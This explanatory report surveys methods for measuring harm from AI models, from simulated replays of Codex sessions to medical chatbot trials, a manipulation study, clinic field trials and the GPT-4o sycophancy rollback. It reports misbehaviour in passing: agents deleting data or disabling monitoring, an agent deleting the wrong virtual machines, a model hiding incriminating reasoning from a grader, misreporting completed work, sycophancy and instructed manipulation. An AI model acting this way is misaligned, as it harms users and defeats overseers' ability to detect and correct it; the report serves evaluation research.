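Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on what their tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, reading files, running programs and contacting other services. Many of those files and services will have changed by the time of the replay. Evaluators also can't safely let an unreleased model act on the live versions, since it might delete or leak something.

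Williams and colleagues instead simulated the tools with a language model. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, choosing only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. They gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original session.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. It can also reproduce temporary failures, which matter because unexpected tool errors often lead to misbehaviour.
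- **A copy of the code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run many commands on this copy and return the real output.
- **A database of tool calls and results from other sessions.** This shows the simulator what a given tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a service would probably have returned without changing anything.

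To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Each aid the researchers tested helped on its own.

This is a large improvement, but a simulated session can pass for real and still be wrong. A simulator could report that a backup exists when none did, and the judge would have no reason to flag it. The result also depends on the judge. In the GPT-5.6 work, GPT-5.6 Sol was both the replayed model and the judge, and the simulated version passed for real 42% of the time. This lower figure could reflect a better judge, a model that departs further from the original sessions, or both.

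Comparing the replay's rates of misbehaviour with known rates is a more relevant check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions, the rates were just about within the margin of error of those in real internal use. That supports the method for a model that behaves much like the one in the original sessions. But the replay may be least reliable for the actions an evaluator most wants to know about, such as trying to get round an access restriction. If a new model does something very different from the original, the original session contains no matching result and the simulator has to invent more.

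Some evidence suggests that replay can still detect such a change. In replayed internal sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol took more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as misaligned actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size in real internal use. Some of the replayed openings came from sessions with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this wasn't purely a forecast from old traffic.

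OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later replay of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the grader finds misalignment by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that the grader can no longer detect. Astra also caused fewer unwanted outcomes in OpenAI's mock workplaces, so the improvement is probably at least partly real. OpenAI doesn't treat the replay as a direct measure of safety for customers, whose work differs from its employees'.

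### Using public conversations instead

Outside evaluators can replay WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. They used the replies to forecast how often each model would misbehave in ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with the real rates. The mean error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

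With an error of 2.44, evaluators can distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but they can't detect a 50% increase from one model to the next. The 63.9% result shows that WildChat helps little with such close comparisons.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to judge misaligned behaviour. With the reasoning hidden, the mean error for the categories of misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The effect probably varies between behaviours, since a grader can often recognise an invented personal experience from the reply alone but may need the reasoning to see that the model knew a claim was false.

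Sheahan and Carroll ran a separate analysis of WildChat with 19 categories and five models, adding o3 and GPT-5. Its errors were larger, with a mean for misaligned behaviour of 3.6 when the reasoning was visible and 4.0 when it was hidden. Hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Across all categories, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Encouragingly, replaying WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the original conversations took place long before that model existed.

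The forecasts were much worse for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They report errors there about 37 times as large as in other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the mean of 3.6. Six of the eight misaligned behaviours are on the agentic list, and an error can't be lower than 1, so the mean for all eight should have been at least 28. Sheahan and Carroll call the 37 a raw figure, so it may be a different kind of average, inflated by a few very large errors. The exact number deserves little weight, but it is unsurprising that WildChat does badly here, since about two-thirds of the conversations in one of their samples had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

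Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also appear in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings almost matched (a correlation of 0.97). Petri targets rare and serious misbehaviour, whereas WildChat is mostly ordinary chat, so they suggest that both rankings may reflect general quality. GPT-5.4 might also be lenient towards replies from other OpenAI models. Grading with o3 gave nearly the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Without the other companies' traffic, this comparison can't show whether WildChat predicts how often their models give misaligned replies in real use.

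### What a replayed reply leaves out

Replay supplies only the behaviour rate in the harm formula, since nobody receives the new reply. It also stops after one turn. Suppose the old model told someone like James to put his inheritance in savings, and the new model asks whether he has any debts. A grader would see a sensible question but not the advice the new model would give after his answer. To continue, the evaluator would need a simulated user, who might answer more clearly and politely than James would. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but they give no figures.

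The old model also wrote all the earlier replies. If it had spent 20 messages agreeing with a user's delusion, the new model would be continuing a conversation that might never have developed with it. The comparison between GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's openings includes this effect, and changing the openings altered the rate by no more than a factor of about 2.5 in any category. That is reassuring for two similar models, but a model with a very different manner could change its users' behaviour much more.

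Replay also misses requests that people don't make until a new model or tool can handle them, such as asking a chatbot to move money between accounts. The evaluator has to construct test cases for these requests or wait for people to use the new model or tool.

Replay also can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to work for behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which trouble seems likely, then reweighting the results. This would help with a rare failure that some old conversations could trigger, but not with one that depends on an ability the old model didn't have.

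The consequences of a model's reply can depend on facts outside it, as an example from OpenAI's internal monitoring shows. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and removed their working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might have been lost. A replay with a good simulator could show the agent choosing the wrong machines, but whether anyone lost work would depend on what was on the machine and whether they had another copy.

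### Who has checked the method

OpenAI's researchers designed the method, made the forecasts, supplied the graders and measured the outcomes on data that only the company holds. They registered the forecasts publicly, which makes them harder to change quietly, and published several unfavorable results. But no outside group seems to have repeated the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes the findings without testing them.

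Outsiders could repeat the WildChat replays through the models' public interfaces, but they couldn't check the real rates that OpenAI scored the forecasts against. Another developer could run the whole procedure on its own traffic, which would show whether the results depend on ChatGPT's users or OpenAI's software.

OpenAI also failed to check its own forecasts for at least one model, GPT-5.5, because after publishing them it changed the replay software so much that it couldn't fairly compare them with the real rates. It promised to make such comparisons possible in future. As of the GPT-5.6 card in July 2026, the company had compared ChatGPT forecasts with outcomes for three models, and only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind.

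## Studies in which people use the model under controlled conditions

Replay can't show what people conclude or do after reading a model's reply, because nobody receives the reply. To find that out, an evaluator can recruit participants, give them a task and randomly choose who gets to use the model. If the two groups then differ in what they believe or do by more than chance would produce, access to the model is the likely cause. This comes close to measuring the harm probability directly for those people and that task.

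### Setting up the comparison

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions. In the first, people do the task with ordinary tools such as web search. In the second, the model does it alone, and in the third, people do it with the model's help. Vaccaro and colleagues want to know whether models make people better at causing harm, which they measure as

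U = HAI / H

Here HAI is how well people perform with the model and H is how well they perform without it. A U of 1 means the model made no difference. The ratio also works for useful tasks, where a value below 1 means people did worse with the model. Comparing people's performance when they use the model with the model's performance alone shows how much of its ability they failed to use.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran all three conditions to test chatbots as a source of medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

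The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. In each scenario, participants chose a healthcare service and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

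### Following the right answer from the model to the person

The models did very well when the researchers gave them the full scenario and asked the questions directly. On average, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Much of this was lost once people were involved:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
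| Model's replies in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that the control group, who used their usual sources, named a relevant condition in 47% of cases. U is therefore at most about 0.73, meaning that people who used a chatbot did worse than the control group.

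The results for choosing a healthcare service were less bad. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate the urgency. The choice of service matters more for harm than the name of the illness, and the study found no sign that chatbots were worse than web search for making that choice.

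Part of the drop from 94.9% may come from the scoring, because a longer list of conditions is more likely to include a correct one. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering the same question may well name more. List length can explain why they did worse than the control group only if the control group also wrote longer lists.

### Which losses the transcripts show

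The first loss is visible in the transcripts, since readers can check whether the model named a relevant condition. To find out why it often didn't, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed for a correct answer. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

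In a scenario based on a bleed around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent answers to similar messages, but the missing detail might also explain the difference. The advice to lie down was poor either way, because the doctors' list for this scenario also included meningitis.

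The researchers could identify the omissions because they had written the scenarios. An evaluator reading the same chat in production traffic wouldn't know that the headache had been sudden and would have to ask the user. Doctors get such facts by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis made from the referral letter and history alone matched the accepted one. The paper uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients first say and the tidy cases in medical benchmarks.

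The second loss was larger, and the transcripts don't show it. Even when the models mentioned a relevant condition, roughly half the participants or more left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants named, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. A careful reader of the transcripts could see that the models mixed right and wrong suggestions, and might guess that people would struggle to choose between them, but wouldn't know how many chose wrongly.

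An evaluator relying on transcripts might have ranked the models in the wrong order. Command R+ named a relevant condition in the most conversations, yet the people using it identified the fewest relevant conditions on average. The margins of error overlap, so the reversal could be due to chance.

Readers don't always agree on what happened in a conversation. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters assessed the communication in 12 of the study's longest conversations without knowing which model had written the replies or whether the participant had chosen correctly. When a model failed to respond, one rater assumed a technical fault and the other saw "hostile" behaviour.

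### Replacing the participants with simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They gave it each scenario, told it to speak as someone with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. The simulated patients chose the right service in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. Both rates were much higher than the human participants'. The simulated patients' results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did.

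To see whether the simulation at least predicted which scenarios people would find difficult, the researchers fitted a line relating human scores to simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people also scored ten points higher on average.

| Model consulted | Slope for choosing a service | Slope for naming a condition |
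|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulation had no predictive value for naming conditions. Bean and colleagues call it weakly predictive for choosing a service, which may be slightly harsh. The simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, so they varied much more than the human scores, which flattens the fitted line. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, they imply correlations of about 0.7 for GPT-4o, 0.6 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Command R+. The simulation may therefore have partly indicated which scenarios were hard, although ten scenarios are too few to be confident. It was still a poor guide to how often people would choose correctly, and simulated customers were similarly poor guides on some τ-Bench tasks.

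The models' scores on exam questions were also largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. The researchers took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the models scored higher on these questions than participants using them did on the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario that fewer than 20% of its users got right.

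### Old models, imaginary illnesses and paid volunteers

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since released much more capable models. The researchers accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would too. One of the researchers argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain in triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care). A study that tests only the model's advice can't show whether people using it would do better, because the larger loss came after the model had named the condition. A newer model could reduce that loss by asking better questions and giving one clear recommendation, but researchers would have to test it with people to find out.

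The participants also weren't ill. They read a description of someone else's symptoms, with some irrelevant details added so that they had to work out what mattered. It isn't obvious whether real patients would do better or worse. A person with a real headache knows how it started and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may also be too frightened to describe it clearly.

Each participant received £2.25, which is little incentive to spend long on a conversation. Low effort could explain much of the gap between people using chatbots and the models alone. It is a weaker explanation for the gap between those people and the control group, who received the same fee, unless getting a useful answer from a chatbot takes more effort than finding a health website.

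A repeat of the study would also need a different control group. AI-written summaries were still uncommon in search results in 2024, so people who searched the web mostly read pages such as the health service's. If a control group were told to use its normal sources now, many of its members would probably read AI answers.

A more recent trial suggests that product design can help. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 US adults on the Google Health App a chance to prepare for a doctor's visit, and randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with minimal instructions or to one of two versions of an agent that followed a structured series of steps. Independent clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's, better suited to the patient's health, and about as safe. People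 who used the agents were also more likely to say that they felt prepared and knew what to ask.

These participants used a real health app, which answers some of the objections to Bean and colleagues' study. But everyone in the trial had a chatbot, and the survey came immediately after the conversation, so the results don't show whether anyone was better prepared than they would have been without one. Participants' belief that a chatbot helped them is also weak evidence that it did. In Bean and colleagues' study, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done worse at identifying conditions and no better at choosing a service.

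### When manipulative text doesn't predict changed minds

People in the medical study failed to use correct information, whereas an evaluator studying manipulation wants to know whether people resist harmful text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason. It distinguishes process harm, which is the harm of the attempt itself, from outcome harm, which occurs if the person changes a belief or action to their own detriment.

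Researchers at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, investment or health from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards with one-sided arguments. The rest had at least five exchanges with the model, which had secret instructions to push them towards one option. One version of the instructions told the model to use manipulative techniques, while the other gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

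Participants then rated their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or donate part of their roughly $3 bonus to a campaigning charity. The charities were invented, as were the investment funds and food supplements in the other experiments, but participants only learned this at the end.

A model grader searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't. The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in how often people changed their view on the policy or acted on it, though an evaluator with only the transcripts would conclude that the version told to manipulate was more than three times as manipulative. On most measures, both versions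 affected people more than the cards did.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. This doesn't show that appeals to fear backfire, because the model may have made such appeals when someone was already resisting, and the researchers didn't adjust these results for the number of comparisons.

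In the other two subjects, instructions to manipulate made the model more effective at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at reversing their preferences about supplements. The researchers had checked the grader only on policy conversations, so they didn't count cues in the investment and supplement conversations and can't say how closely the cues tracked the outcomes.

Outcomes in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The model had the most effect on investment decisions and the least on health, but the health cards it was compared with were unusually persuasive, which would have made its effect look smaller. Whatever the cause of these differences, an evaluator couldn't safely assume that a rate measured among British investors would hold for Indian patients.

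The study's measure of success includes people who changed their minds because of a good argument, so participants' answers alone can't show that manipulation worked. The evaluator also needs the transcripts to know what the model did. If the grader is accurate and the conversations resemble real ones, transcripts alone are enough to support a claim that the model attempts manipulation. The resemblance matters because the rate of manipulative cues was higher when the researchers replaced the participants with simulated people.

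### Harms that build up over weeks

A single session can't show whether someone comes to depend on a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as compulsive checking.

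Automated classifiers scored the more than 300,000 messages, and text was the most supportive format on most measures. On average, 47% of text replies were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice. Text replies ignored the user's boundaries 3% of the time, compared with 14% for the engaging voice. A grader looking for cold or intrusive replies would have favoured text.

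On the questionnaires, by contrast, people in both voice groups finished less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. The differences were small, at 0.07 and 0.11 points for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. They are also harder to interpret because of the adjustment. People spent longer with the voices, averaging 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice compared with 4.4 for text. If the voice itself kept them talking, adjusting for time removes part of its effect. The advantages of voice were smaller among people who used the chatbot most.

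Emotional language in a conversation wasn't a reliable sign of who was at risk. Among heavy users, those assigned non-personal topics became more emotionally dependent than those who could talk about anything, so a grader searching for intimate conversations would have missed the more dependent group.

The finding most relevant to harm is also the least certain. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and participants' daily averages ranged from one to 28 minutes. Someone whose friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

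The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but holidays or the season could explain both changes. Random assignment supports conclusions about the effects of voice and topic, but the trial can't show whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier than not using one.

### When the model seems to make no difference

Some controlled studies find little difference between people with a model and people without one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work in a biology laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each person was in. In the group with models, 5.2%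 completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, although the models had scored well on biology benchmarks.

These percentages represent four and five people. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have made completion much less likely or more than twice as likely. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating such a result as proof of safety. They recommend deciding in advance the smallest increase that would matter and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. To claim that a model is safe, the evaluator should then show that the effect falls within limits set beforehand.

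The laboratory trial is some evidence against the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, because 5 is well outside the interval. Testing for a doubling would require roughly 500 people in each group, and this study already took eight weeks of laboratory work with 153.

Developers may replace a model before such a study is finished. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using data from earlier trials to predict U for a new model from its benchmark scores, and repeating the trial only as a spot check or when the prediction is worrying. The medical study is a reason for caution, because benchmark scores there were poor predictors of how well people did. But that study compared scores across scenarios, so benchmarks might still predict which of two models helps people more.

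### Real stakes, free choice and time

Ethics limits what any of these experiments can put at risk. Akbulut and colleagues couldn't let the model talk people out of their savings, so participants could lose at most a small bonus. Someone who gives up a dollar after a persuasive chat might refuse to move $10,000, or might be more vulnerable when the subject is their own debt. To test dangerous abilities, researchers have to substitute safer tasks, and performance on these doesn't always predict performance on the dangerous ones.

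Participants also don't choose when or why to use the model. Bean and colleagues required them to send the chatbot at least one message, and recruited a sample that resembled the UK population rather than the people who ask chatbots about their health. Someone asking at home may be awake at 3 a.m. with chest pain, or may already have seen a doctor and disliked the answer. As with constructed tests, evaluators have to use records of real use to determine how often each context occurs.

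Four weeks may also be too short for some harms to appear. A person might use a chatbot lightly for a year, then rely on it heavily after a divorce. Paying people to talk to a chatbot every day could create a habit they wouldn't otherwise have, or could prevent one by making the conversations feel like a chore.

*More than Decision Support* (2026) gives up experimental control to get closer to these conditions. It followed real patients over time and asked them to share their chatbot conversations, describe how the chatbot had affected their emotions, and report what they had discussed with their doctors. Such records can show that a patient brought a chatbot's suggestion to an appointment, but not what would have happened without the chatbot, because the patients chose when to consult it. A field trial in a clinic can include both real patients and a comparison group.

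## Observing a model in live use: field studies and staged releases

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, hosted two field trials of this kind in 2025. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a year's supervised internship. Penda gave some officers AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads their notes during a visit. It shows a green tick, a yellow warning that the officer can ignore, or a red alert that they must acknowledge before continuing. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report on the first trial, and Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report on the second. Between them, the two studies used nearly all the main ways of observing a model in live use:

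| Method | What the evaluator learns | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits and interviews | How people fit the model into their work, including obstacles nobody thought to measure | How common those obstacles are elsewhere |
| Silent trial | What the model would have said about real cases as they arose | How people would have responded |
| Randomised field trial | How much access to the model changes real outcomes | Rare or slow harms |
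| Staged release | The same comparison, with far more people | Any harm the developer doesn't measure |
| Follow-up of users | What happened after the interaction | People who don't reply |
| Incident reports | Serious individual cases, including unexpected ones | How often they occur, and harms nobody connects to the model |

### What a visit reveals

Google researchers visited 11 clinics in Thailand that were using the company's system to check photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. In earlier tests, the system had detected the disease about as accurately as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that in its first six months in the clinics, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor in quality to grade.

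The researchers could have taken that percentage from the system's logs, but they learned its cause and consequences by visiting the clinics. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken. If the system rejected an image, the patient had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections also delayed screening, and a two-hour outage at one clinic cut the number of people screened that day from 200 to 100. The researchers then changed the procedure so that a specialist would review rejected images before anyone had to travel.

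Similarly, Penda's staff tested AI Consult extensively before release, but they didn't find that it was often too slow until they shadowed officers at every clinic. The delay grew with the number of simultaneous requests. Engineers rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average. Penda also learned that some officers wrote up a visit after the patient had gone to collect their medicine, so a warning about the prescription came too late, though an evaluator who read only the warning would have thought it good advice.

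An observer can change the behavior they came to study. For example, an officer who is being watched may read an alert they would normally dismiss. Evaluators can check for this by comparing logs from days with and without an observer.

### Recording outputs without showing them

In a silent trial, the model runs on real cases as they arise, and the evaluator records its outputs without showing them to anyone who could act on them. Like replay, a silent trial uses real inputs, but it also runs on the live software, so it can reveal missing data and slow connections. The evaluator can also compare the model's advice with what people did without it.

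Penda ran AI Consult in this way for officers who didn't have access to it. Its main measure was the share of visits "left in red", where the tool's last assessment of some part of the visit was still a red alert. In the first month, officers who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who couldn't. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and concluded that officers were often not acting on them. Without the silent group, Penda wouldn't have known how many visits would have ended in red anyway.

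Penda then appointed "peer champions" to coach their colleagues and told each officer how their rate compared with everyone else's. The share of visits left in red fell substantially among officers with the tool.

A silent trial can't show whether people will tire of alerts or trust them too much. It also poses an ethical problem, since the model may correctly flag a dangerous prescription when nobody is checking its outputs. The evaluator should decide beforehand whether anyone will monitor the outputs and when they would step in.

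### Better notes, but no clear change in outcomes

In the first trial, Penda randomly assigned half the officers in each clinic to use AI Consult from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The analysis covers 39,579 visits to 106 officers. (The paper's abstract gives 39,849, which doesn't match the totals for the two groups.) A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know about the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

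Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues also calculate that the tool would prevent one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits and one treatment error in every 13.9. These figures imply that physicians found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits without the tool and treatment errors in just over half. Some of these errors probably hurt nobody, since the physicians' list of problems included leaving out patient education or a follow-up plan.

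The physicians saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Penda's routine follow-up calls came closer to measuring harm. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients responded.

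OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its employees co-wrote it. Penda was also coaching officers during the main study period, so the results reflect the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

The second trial ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025 without added incentives to use the tool. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

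The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool led to between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

Experts again preferred the notes written with AI Consult, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high. The headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) emphasises this improvement. The improvement doesn't necessarily conflict with the main result, because only about 2% of patients in either group had a treatment failure, which left little room to do better, and two weeks may be too short for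 the benefits of a better diagnosis to appear. But an evaluator who had only the notes from these clinics might have expected a clearer benefit to patients.

### Separating the tool's effect from everything else

Both trials assigned officers to groups rather than patients, because an officer can't easily forget the tool's advice between one patient and the next. Like conversations from one user, patients of the same officer tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. The usual correction is

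design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the average number of patients per officer and ICC (the intraclass correlation) measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. The second trial analysed about 91 patients per officer. If the ICC were 0.01, a value chosen for illustration, the design effect would be 1.9, and the trial's 9,347 patients would provide about as much information as 4,900 independently assigned ones.

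Officers in the two groups also worked side by side and could share what they had learned. A configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to AI Consult. The first trial may also have affected the second, which started four days later in the same network. During the first trial, the share of visits in which the tool initially raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had it, which suggests that they had learned to avoid the alerts. If some of these officers were in the second trial's control group, they would have brought their new habits with them, making any benefit of the tool harder to detect.

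### Harms too rare for a trial

During the second trial, the hospitalisations of 27 patients and six deaths were reported as serious adverse events. Independent reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. The paper's abstract describes the tool as safe. According to its discussion, however, the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and the similar results don't establish equal safety. Detecting a modest difference in events such as hospitalisation or death would take more than 100,000 patients.

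If AI Consult caused one death in every 10,000 visits, the chance of even one such death among the 4,693 patients in the AI group would be only 37%, and the reviewers would still have to recognise the cause. Penda records over 1,000 visits a day, so if every officer used the tool, one of these deaths would occur about every ten days.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This is useful evidence about bad advice, but it doesn't show how often the tool gave a green tick to a mistake.

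Incident reports can reveal some harms that a trial is too small to measure. During the first trial, Penda quickly reviewed every adverse event and found none that the tool's advice had directly caused. Such reviews depend on somebody suspecting the tool. If an officer prescribes the wrong drug and the tool's green tick reassures them, a reviewer may see only the officer's mistake. Evaluators also can't calculate an incident rate from these reports unless they know how many people used the system and what share of incidents users report.

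### Releasing a model to a few users first

A company with millions of users can use a staged release to run a much larger comparison than a clinic can. If it chooses at random who gets the new model first, the comparison is called an A/B test, and the company expands the release only if the results are acceptable. For a harm that affects a share of users, the number needed in each group is roughly

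n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average rate of harm in the two groups and d is the difference the evaluator wants to detect. The factor of 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 1 to 1.5 cases per 10,000 users, the evaluator would need about 800,000 users in each group.

At the higher rate in this calculation, 120 of the 800,000 people with the new model would be harmed during the test, about 40 more than if they had kept the old one. The developer should therefore decide in advance what result would stop the release. It should also allow for how many times it checks the data, since frequent checks make a false alarm more likely.

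Even with random assignment, comparing users misses harm to third parties. The comparison also covers only what the developer measures, which is how OpenAI missed a harm in 2025.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

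Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests and an A/B test with a small number of users. The offline results looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway and later said this was the wrong decision.

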